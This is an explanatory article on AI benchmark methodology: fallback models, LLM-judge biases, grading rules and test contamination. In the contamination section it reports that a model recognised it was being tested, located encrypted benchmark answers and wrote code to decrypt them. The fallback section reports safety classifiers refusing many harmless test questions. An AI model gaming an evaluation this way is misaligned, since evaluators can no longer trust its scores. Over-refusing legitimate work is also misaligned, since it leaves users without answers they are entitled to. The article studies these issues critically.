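The most likely explanation is a new estimate of the share of text that Fable 5 reads from the cache. Artificial Analysis calculates costs from live measurements of this share, which it updates, rather than from the share it observed during the test. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and was unavailable by 16 June, so there was little data for the first estimate. A fairly small correction would have been enough. The 139,000 tokens that Fable 5 wrote per task cost about $7, which leaves about $24 of the original $31 for reading. If the share read from the cache rose from 86% to 95%, the cost of reading would fall to about $15, and the total to about $22. This calculation is rough, and Artificial Analysis has not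 confirmed the cause.

Cost comparisons should use figures from the same date. The July article found that Opus 5 at max effort cost 20% less than Fable 5. With the June figure for Fable 5, the saving would have appeared to be 43%.

The time per task is an estimate too. Artificial Analysis (2026) divides the number of tokens a model writes by its typical speed and adds the time spent running commands. Fable 5 wrote about 91 tokens per second, so its 139,000 tokens would take about 25.5 minutes. Its commands took another 3.1 minutes, for a total of about 28.5 minutes. The estimate depends on the speed of the provider's servers, so it can change even if the model stays the same. For GLM-5.2, it fell from about 20 minutes at launch to 16.3 minutes six days later.

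### When an older model does some of the work

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that screen each request, to prevent people from using its strongest models for harm. Fable 5's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of AI models, but they also flagged many harmless test questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (The Batch, 2026), flagged requests in Claude Code automatically went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Evaluators who connected to Fable 5 directly received a refusal, and could count it as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 handles flagged requests, a score reported for "Fable 5" can include work by both models.

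Counting refusals as failures instead of allowing fallback changed some scores only slightly but lowered others sharply. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models on professional tasks, published results both ways. According to The Batch, Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the overall Vals Index with fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MMMU and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the tests that fallback mainly affected. These test academic knowledge and computer skills, not office work.

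Agents' Last Exam ran into the problem on about 35% of its tasks, and it reports the tasks Fable 5 did alone separately from those Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, close to the 23.8% for Codex with GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks Opus 4.8 took over. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure how much weaker Opus 4.8 is, because the two figures cover different tasks, and the ones Opus 4.8 took over may have been harder.

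Office work seems to trigger the safeguards much less often. When Fable 5 launched, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it on only 2% of GDPval-AA tasks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* provides similar evidence. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then released it again under the same name with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Its score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, while its score on the office tasks of APEX-Agents hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

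The roughly 4% fallback rate that Artificial Analysis reported for Fable 5.1 can't be compared with the 8% for Fable 5, because the first is a share of output tokens and the second is a share of tasks. The article doesn't give a rate for AA-Briefcase. Judging by GDPval-AA and APEX-Agents, it was probably small, so fallback is unlikely to account for much of the 122-point gain. Fallback does make the near tie with Opus 5 slightly odd, because Opus 5 was one of the two models that could answer in Fable 5.1's place.

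Fallback has since become common on the leaderboard. The top entries now have labels such as "Max, Default Fallback", which show both the effort setting and the use of fallback. Opus 5's label is only "Max", although Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) states that the company ran its Intelligence Index tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. AA-Briefcase was not yet part of the index in July, so Opus 5 may have run it without a fallback, but readers can't tell from the label.

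Anthropic reports that when safeguards interrupted its tests of Opus 5.5, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks, while Opus 5 completed those on biology and AI development. The software company Zapier tested Opus 5.5 on its own AutomationBench without a fallback model and counted interruptions as failures. Anthropic argues that this lowered the score below what customers would see in practice.

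Anthropic's argument makes sense for a customer, who gets the fallback model's answer instead of no answer. But someone measuring how much the newer model itself has improved needs a score for that model alone. Vals AI publishes both scores, which is the best available approach, especially if evaluators also report how many tasks the fallback affected.

### The same tasks run by two organizations

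GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. Surge AI and Artificial Analysis both run its 100 tasks, which cover 4,592 pages and have 1,275 grading criteria. They differ in two ways:

| | Surge AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The original PDF, through the provider's own document feature | Extracted text, plus images of the pages if the model can process them |
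| Which model grades the answer | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort |

Suppose an answer depends on a table in an annual report. Text extraction might mix up the columns, and a model that can't process images couldn't recover them. A provider's document feature might read the same table correctly or make a different mistake. The two graders could also disagree about whether to accept an incomplete answer. A model could therefore score several points higher in one version than in the other with no difference in its ability, and Artificial Analysis warns that the scores are not directly comparable.

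Both methods are reasonable. Surge AI's is closer to what happens when a customer uploads a PDF. Artificial Analysis avoids the document features because each provider designs its own, so they could hide differences between the models. But its method doesn't give every model identical input either. When a provider limits the number of images per request, Artificial Analysis puts up to four pages into one image. If the document still exceeds the limit, the model gets the later pages only as text.

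APEX-Agents also exists in two versions. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* lists Alibaba's Qwen4 Max first with 59.1%, while the top score on Mercor's leaderboard is 82.4%. The Artificial Analysis version leaves out 28 of the 480 public tasks, uses Stirrup and allows 200 turns instead of 250. The leading models also differ, and Mercor has revised its tasks since their first release, so readers can infer very little about either model from the 23-point gap.

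Different organizations can still get matching results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, Opus 5 scored 51.8% on the public leaderboard and 52.3% in Anthropic's own setup, a difference well within the margin of error. Checks like this show that a developer's setup doesn't noticeably favor its own model, but they are only possible when both sides publish their settings.

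### What a usable result must state

The labels on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard name the model and usually its effort setting. Those for Qwen4 Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro give no setting, though, and Opus 5's label doesn't show whether a fallback model was available. The methodology page covers many of the other conditions. Many news reports and launch announcements give much less. To be usable in a comparison, a result must state:

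- the exact model and the date of the run, because safeguards can change while the name stays the same
- the effort setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, marks the model's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index as a high-effort result
- the harness and its version, the tools it provides and whether the agent had internet access
- the limits on turns, time and output
- the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Artificial Analysis normally uses 0.6 for models that reason, while Vals AI ran Fable 5 at 1.0
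- the number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average or the best of them
- how the evaluator counted refusals, which fallback model it used, and how much of this particular test the fallback model completed
- the version of the benchmark and any tasks the evaluator left out
- the form in which the model received the files, such as original PDFs, extracted text or images
- who or what graded the work
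- the cost and time per task, with the date of the prices and the assumed share of text read from the cache

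## Grading the finished work

After the agent submits its files, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, a grader evaluates them. Some benchmarks check each deliverable against a list of criteria, and others compare it with another deliverable for the same task. The grader can be a professional or an *LLM judge*, a language model given the deliverable and grading instructions. These choices affect which mistakes the grader misses. How a benchmark counts the grader's verdicts can also change which model ranks first.

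### What rubrics and comparisons miss

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a rubric for a task about the sale of a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. The rubric has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that the task writers planted in the files. A simple criterion is whether the agent's report states that one license would stop being exclusive after the sale. A harder one is whether the agent calculates the total financial exposure. Narrow criteria are easier to apply consistently, and a failed one shows what went wrong.

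A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) gives a sample task that a program grades by inspecting databases. The agent must create a folder for auditors with four documents, including financial records that show revenue of $47.2 million. It must also share the folder, mark two technical incidents as resolved and delete an old budget report. The five checks cover the incidents, the folder, the number of files and the auditors' access. As described, none covers the revenue figure or the deletion, so an agent could get both wrong and still pass.

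Invented facts are harder to catch, because no list can include every contract clause a model might make up. Harvey, the company behind the legal benchmark, studied which work lawyers prefer. Artificial Analysis reports that these hallucinations were a primary factor when lawyers chose between two otherwise comprehensive responses.

Pairwise comparison can catch problems that a rubric doesn't mention, because the grader only decides which of two deliverables is better or calls a tie. Harvey has lawyers vote this way and notes that they don't have to follow predetermined criteria. A lawyer can vote against a memo for burying its main conclusion on page nine.

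A grader who compares two deliverables may prefer the more polished one to the more correct one. Graders can easily spot an ugly chart, but they may miss a wrong growth rate in an attractive one unless they recalculate it. The comparison also doesn't establish whether either deliverable is good enough to use.

### How experts graded GDPval

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited graders from each task's occupation. The graders received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and gave detailed reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model across the 220 public tasks. At an hour each, grading one model takes about a year of full-time work, which helps explain why most benchmarks use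 LLM judges.

The comparison was imperfectly blinded. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An expert with strong views about AI could probably have guessed which version came from a person.

The paper measures agreement by scoring each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

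These figures look better than they are because the baseline is about 50%. Two graders flipping coins would reach 50%, as would one who called every comparison a tie. The experts were about 21 points above that baseline and the automated grader about 16. Individual verdicts are therefore unreliable, even from people with years of experience, but an average over 1,980 of them is much more reliable unless the experts share a bias.

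The automated grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less with the experts when it graded OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favor their own answers. They also marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ones the automated grader can't grade, and they still recommend using human experts for grading.

GDPval also shows how much appearance matters to experts. Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked first, stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Experts may be right to reward good design, since clients notice it too, but someone who mainly needed correct calculations might have been better off with GPT-5.

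In a separate experiment, the researchers used a longer prompt to instruct GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of agents that did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers also instructed the model to check its work for correctness, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

### How AA-Briefcase combines the two methods

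Artificial Analysis grades every AA-Briefcase deliverable in three ways:

- **Rubric.** A judge checks whether the deliverable follows the instructions, meets requirements hidden in the source files, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions.
- **Analytical quality.** A judge compares it with another model's deliverable and chooses the more thorough, rigorous and well-supported one.
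- **Presentation.** A judge chooses the more professionally presented of the two.

The company then converts the results into a single rating. Grading presentation separately makes it harder for polish to hide mistakes, because a well-designed deck with the wrong figures still fails the rubric. Separate grades also show where models differ. At launch, Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analytical quality, but Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation. The separation can't be complete, though, because a judge comparing two analyses also sees their layout.

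For each criterion, the rubric judge receives the task instructions and the deliverable, but not the source files. Artificial Analysis tells it to accept a citation that is specific and well formed, even though it can't check the source. For example, a market overview might give a growth rate and cite the board minutes of 14 March. The judge can catch an error if the rubric states the correct rate, but if no criterion covers that figure, an invented rate with an invented citation doesn't lower the rubric score. Leaving out the source files keeps grading manageable when a task has hundreds of them, but it makes the rubric a weak defense against hallucinations.

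The judges are models from three developers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview grade the work against rubrics, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash make the pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis calls each group a panel, but only one judge decides each verdict. The company samples judges so that each panel's work is spread evenly among its members.

The same judge always grades a given rubric criterion. If Gemini grades the criterion about figures in euros for Fable 5, it also grades it for Fable 5.1, so a strict judge is equally strict with both. This design needs a third as many verdicts as a three-way vote, but no other judge can overrule a bad verdict. For its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis instead has three judges grade every criterion and averages their scores.

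### Judges that favor their own family

Judges from several developers are useful because LLM judges tend to favor text from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure, since a judge might score its own family's work higher simply because the work is better. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

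Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated bias from quality by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. They used four families of open models and 9,312 judgments. For each family, they calculated:

*same-family lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges*

Answers from Alibaba's Qwen received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families' answers received more support from their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. One likely reason is familiarity, since a judge can more easily predict text from its own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

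AI judges can favor their own work even when the grading criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas. When a text failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake on its own work, though 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points.

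Pombal and colleagues found that judges' bias toward their own work was considerably stronger in pairwise comparisons than in rubric grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers against each other both with and without a rubric. They placed their own answers 1.22 positions too high with the rubric and 1.26 without it. The two results are consistent if rubric grading reduces the bias by having judges assess one deliverable at a time, and not by giving them written criteria.

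In AA-Briefcase, judges from the same family give about a third of the verdicts on each Claude, GPT or Gemini model, but none of the verdicts on models from Meta, Alibaba or Moonshot. If these judges favored their own family by 6.7 points, the average that Awuni and colleagues measured, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models would gain about 2 points in win rate. This estimate is rough at best, because the study used older, smaller judges and short answers.

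The bias should matter less for the 122-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, since both are Claude models. The near tie with Opus 5 is less certain, because Opus 5 is now one of the pairwise judges. The published methodology describes no rule against Opus 5 grading its own work.

### Length and order

Judges can also reward a deliverable for being longer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this by adding harmless filler text to answers and measuring how much it swayed verdicts. The small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.547 on this measure and the much stronger MiniMax scored about 0.13, so a better judge reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

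Rubrics can also favor length. A forty-page memo has more room than a four-page one to mention every required point, and it loses no points for padding unless a criterion penalizes it. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it scores HealthBench, but describes no such adjustment for AA-Briefcase.

The order of the two deliverables also affects pairwise comparisons. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. They preferred whichever answer came first 77.8% of the time. Stronger judges are much less prone to this. GDPval-AA randomly assigns the deliverables to positions A and B so that the order doesn't systematically help one model, but it still adds noise to the results.

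### What a panel can correct

A panel helps most when its judges make different mistakes. For example, family bias leads a Claude judge and a GPT judge to favor different models. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a balanced panel.

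Panels do much less about errors that judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. He estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula:

*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the panel of nine judges is worth 2.18 votes, and a panel of three would be worth about 1.7. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

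AA-Briefcase therefore probably loses little accuracy by using one judge per verdict. Rotating the judges already spreads out family bias, and a vote would not correct an error that all three made, such as overrating dense charts and confident prose.

The best way to find shared errors is to have people grade some of the same deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues did this for GDPval, so readers know how far its automated grader departs from experts. Artificial Analysis' methodology gives no such figure for AA-Briefcase. That makes it hard to know whether a lead in analytical quality reflects what a senior consultant would value or preferences that current language models share.

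### How the counting rule changes the result

Once the verdicts are in, a benchmark can report the average share of criteria that a model passed, or the share of tasks on which it passed all of them. Imagine two models that each do five tasks with ten criteria per task:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Task 2 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Task 3 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
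| Task 4 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Task 5 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| **Share of criteria passed** | **90%** | **80%** |
| **Tasks with every criterion passed** | **0%** | **60%** |

Model A meets a larger share of the criteria, but Model B completes more tasks. A customer who reviews every document anyway may prefer A, whose work always needs a small correction. One who wants to delegate whole tasks may prefer B, but would still have to find out which two deliverables were bad.

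The gap between the two measures is large. On EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, Fable 5 led at launch by passing 79% of checks, but completed only 51% of tasks. In the auditors' task, an agent that put a fifth file in the folder would score zero. On AA-Briefcase, the same model completed only 3% of tasks at launch. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%, even with partial credit.

Grupen and colleagues defend the all-or-nothing rule for legal work. They argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal. This argument is persuasive for a report that goes straight to a client, but less so for a draft that a lawyer will review. The rule also penalizes a missing deadline in a table as heavily as a missed reason to abandon the purchase.

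When rubrics are long, the rule also makes scores extremely sensitive to the pass rate on individual criteria, so a modest improvement can look like a breakthrough. Harvey's private tasks have a median of 55 criteria. If a model had a 96% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would complete about 11% of tasks with 55 criteria. At 99%, it would complete about 58%.

Grading errors have the same effect. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria, a perfect deliverable would also have only a 58% chance of passing. Faulty criteria are worse, since a single one makes a task impossible. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which runs Harvey's private tasks, reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria. If they were all in different tasks, 14% of the 120 tasks had been impossible. Under average scoring, the same faults would have lowered a model's score by only about 0.3 percentage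 points.

In the Vals AI results, two models rank differently depending on the measure. Qwen 4 Max passed more criteria than Meta's Muse Ember (95.7% to 95.5%) but completed fewer tasks (21.3% to 25.0%). Both differences are small enough to be chance, so neither model is clearly better.

Artificial Analysis adds another condition to its version, Harvey LAB-AA. After Harvey's finding about what lawyers prefer, the two companies introduced a check for *material hallucinations*, meaning false statements that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. One such statement reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* shows how much this can matter:

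| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |

Muse Spark 1.3 passed the most rubric criteria of these four models but has the lowest headline score. It averaged more than one seriously misleading statement per task, so its work would be risky to send to a client.

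However, the hallucination check depends heavily on one developer's model. One judge lists possible false statements, and another reexamines each one against the source documents. Artificial Analysis chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the checker after comparing alternatives. Among the top 15 entries on the leaderboard, every OpenAI model has between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the others range from 0.36 to 1.68. OpenAI's models may be that much more careful, but given the evidence on family bias, a second check with another developer's model would make the result much more convincing. Artificial Analysis says it found minimal family bias among the three rubric judges, but this doesn't settle whether the hallucination checker is biased.

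AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across simulated business apps, compromises by giving partial credit for completed objectives but no credit if the agent breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. AA-Briefcase uses the average share of criteria met in its rating, so a model can rank higher without completing any more tasks in full.

### What graders found wrong

On AA-Briefcase, the typical failure shifts from poor execution in weaker models to missed requirements in stronger ones. Artificial Analysis also found incorrect or unfinished analysis and formatting errors at every level of model capability. It compared only the mix of failures within each group of models, so stronger models don't necessarily miss more requirements in total.

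Even the strongest group of models had a lot of room to improve, since a model needed to pass only 30% of criteria on average to qualify. The group's pass rate fell as criteria required more files, and weaker models' pass rates fell even more. But the strongest models also failed nearly half of the criteria that required only the prompt, so finding information was not their only problem.

GDPval's experts described similar failures, although its tasks involve far fewer files. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the human professional was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini's and Grok's responses frequently lacked a promised file or didn't use the data provided. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

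Some of the work that lost was still acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at a sample of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's in nearly half of their ratings, better in 23%, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. The catastrophic category, about 3% of ratings, covered mistakes such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. A pairwise score counts a catastrophic mistake as one loss, the same as a slightly less detailed memo.

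## Keeping the tasks private and what that protects against

A grader sees only the files an agent submits, so a memorized market overview earns the same marks as one the agent worked out for itself. Artificial Analysis keeps the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks secret to prevent this. But secrecy stops only some of the ways a model can gain an unearned advantage.

### Test items in the training data

The most obvious problem that keeping the tasks private protects against is a model training on the test itself. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a benchmark posted online tends to end up in the training data even if nobody intends to cheat.

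To measure how much this inflates scores, researchers need fresh questions of the same difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a set for GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic that had been online since 2021. Human writers produced the 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps per problem, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve.

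Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact wording tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. So contamination was real, but it explained very little of what the best models could do, because they could also solve new problems similar to the ones they may have seen.

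Coding benchmarks have had more trouble. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs that programmers had already fixed in public software, so the solutions were on the web before the benchmark existed. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It had found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem description, for some of the tasks. It had also found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, which were ones an earlier model often failed. The two problems make each other worse, because if a faulty test accepts only one fix, a model that remembers that fix beats a model that writes an equally good one.

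Keeping the tasks private prevents this kind of contamination completely, as long as nothing leaks. For office work, the rubric needs more protection than the request. A leaked request for a market overview would help a model little, but a leaked criterion that requires figures in euros would be worth a point.

### Paraphrases and practice tasks

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text, but this misses paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a small open model on reworded questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The model matched GPT-4's score on MMLU, and standard text-matching filters did not catch the reworded questions.

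That was a deliberate demonstration, and accidental exposure would usually have a much smaller effect. Anthropic gave a more natural example in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document released with the model in November 2025. The model reached the correct answer to a problem from the AIME mathematics exam through incorrect reasoning. Anthropic suspected that reworded AIME problems had got past its filters.

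Keeping tasks private also prevents training on paraphrases, because nobody can reword a task without seeing it. Developers can still write new tasks in the same style and train on those, which is probably the most important way to train for an office-work benchmark. Mercor's practice tasks raised open models' scores on APEX-Agents, and they would have worked just as well if the benchmark had been secret.

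A model can also learn the format of a test without anyone outside the developer knowing. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which the test-taker has to infer a rule from a few colored grids. Its makers report top scores only on unpublished tasks to reduce overfitting and contamination, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Even so, when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors, the model referred to the numbers by their correct ARC colors. It had evidently learned a lot about ARC during training, but the makers could not determine how much this helped it with puzzles it had never seen.

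Artificial Analysis publishes a sample AA-Briefcase project, the instructions for the agent and the rubric judge, the names of the judge models, and the code of its harness. A developer could use this material to train a model on similar tasks. They could invent a company, generate its Slack messages and board papers, write a rubric, and run the training in the same harness with the same judges.

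Much of what the model learned this way would be useful to customers, such as how to find the current version of a forecast in a messy folder. But because the rubric judge can't check cited sources, training against it would also reward specific, well-formed citations whether or not the sources supported them.

Artificial Analysis could make this harder by keeping its prompts secret, but then outsiders couldn't notice weaknesses like this one. Publishing them is probably better, since developers can guess most of what an office-work benchmark rewards anyway.

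### Answers that agents find during the test

An agent with web access can look up answers during a test, even if the model never saw them in training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined the search logs of agents taking three question-and-answer benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of the questions, the agents had found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on the dataset site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

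Blocking a site is a weak defense against a determined agent. In March 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In nine cases, the model came across answers that had leaked onto the web, mostly in research papers. In two others, it suspected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers and wrote code to decrypt them. When Anthropic reran the affected questions with tighter restrictions, the score fell only from 86.8% to 86.6%. But the answers were encrypted to prevent models from reading them, and more capable agents will presumably get around that protection more often.

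Keeping tasks private helps only if their answers are private too. For example, the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, are unpublished but involve real open-source projects, so a solution may exist on the web. Artificial Analysis therefore scans a record of what each agent did and gives a score of zero to any attempt that looked up the solution.

AA-Briefcase avoids the problem by running offline. Some of its source files are real documents that an agent with a browser might be able to trace. GDPval-AA is much more exposed because it uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI published and lets its agents search the web.

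Web access can also leak a private test. An agent might paste a distinctive sentence from a task into a search engine, which then has a record of it. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, doesn't allow web search in its tests, according to its *ARC Prize Verified*.

### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can get an inflated score on a private test without seeing any of the tasks. If it submits ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that score will usually overstate the model's ability, because its lead over the other versions is likely to be partly luck.

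*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Arena, a site where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. Meta privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4. Arena allowed a few large developers to do this and to publish only the scores they chose. To see how much luck affected the scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 points apart. Arena disputed the study's conclusions, arguing that every developer was free to submit more versions and that testing which version people prefer is a normal part of improving a product.

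Arena's defense is reasonable as far as the product is concerned. If the versions really differ, choosing the one that people prefer gives customers a better model. The trouble is that the developer then advertises the same score that it used to make the choice. A simple calculation shows the size of the error. If all the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the expected advantage of the winner is:

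*expected advantage = typical random error × a factor that depends on the number of versions*

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best score among identical versions will be too high by an average of about 0.6 times the typical random error for two versions, 1.5 times for ten and 2.0 times for 27. If the typical error on AA-Briefcase were 15 points, the best of ten would score about 23 points too high and the best of 27 about 30 points too high. Both figures are far smaller than the 122-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but larger than the nine-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in September.

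Keeping the tasks private does not stop a developer from testing several versions of a model and choosing the one that scores best, because the developer needs only the scores. Limiting the number of tests helps, as does retesting the chosen version on new tasks. ARC Prize Foundation tells developers that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release, but neither the AA-Briefcase launch article nor the benchmark's methodology sets a limit on how many versions a developer may have tested. There is no evidence that Anthropic used the scores to choose between versions.

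### What a gap between public and private scores shows

Some benchmarks have both public and private tasks. If a model does much better on the public ones, it may have trained on them.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark that Scale AI released in September 2025, has a public set from open-source projects and a private set from the code of startups. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public tasks, but on the private ones GPT-5 solved about 15% and Claude Opus 4.1 about 18%. These gaps would be expected from contamination, but they could also arise if commercial code is harder to work with. Unlike Zhang and colleagues with GSM1k, Scale AI did not match the two sets for difficulty, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

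ARC Prize Foundation handles this better by stating in advance how large a difference it expects. It applies these limits when it decides whether to accept a new result from outside researchers:

| Benchmark | Which tasks are easier | Largest acceptable difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Private | 15 percentage points |

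A system that scored 60% on public tasks and 52% on private ones would pass on ARC-AGI-1 and fail on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also tracks the difference between public and private scores over time. If the difference shrinks, the private tasks may have started to leak. But it would also shrink if models scored near 100% on both sets, so it becomes a less useful sign of leaks as models improve.

Artificial Analysis has prepared for a similar check on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. In October it removed 600 questions from the scored set because it had published them earlier, and it chose a new public sample on which models perform about as well as they do on the private questions. If a later model does noticeably better on the sample than on the private questions, contamination will be a plausible explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the revision lowered scores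 by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. This drop is not good evidence of contamination, because the company also removed questions that had become too easy.

Interpreting any of these gaps requires knowing what data the developer trained on, and usually only the developer knows. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 initially misstated which ARC-AGI data the company had used in training, and Anthropic later corrected it. The ARC foundation publishes its public tasks for research and development and allows training on them, so the error may not have hidden anything improper. But an outsider probably couldn't have discovered it from the scores. Since a developer can make this mistake in a document it has good reason to check, a general assurance that a model "was not trained on the test" deserves some caution.

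### Public, partly public and fully private benchmarks

Office-work benchmarks differ in how much of their material is public. Mercor released all 480 APEX-Agents tasks in January 2026, along with the rubrics and reference answers. Anyone can examine the tasks, find mistakes, and rerun the test, which let Artificial Analysis produce its own version. But a developer can also train on the exact criteria. A high score from a model released in late 2026 therefore needs more supporting evidence than one from January, when no model could have been trained on the published tasks.

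OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and kept the other 1,100 private. The headline results at launch came from the 220 public tasks, and keeping the rest private doesn't protect later scores on those 220. The private tasks would be most useful for comparison. If OpenAI tested a new model on both sets and the results matched, readers would have much less reason to worry about the public set.

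AA-Briefcase is fully private, which gives it the best protection against memorization but prevents outsiders from checking whether a rubric is fair or a task is possible. They have to judge 91 hidden tasks by one public scenario that the company chose.

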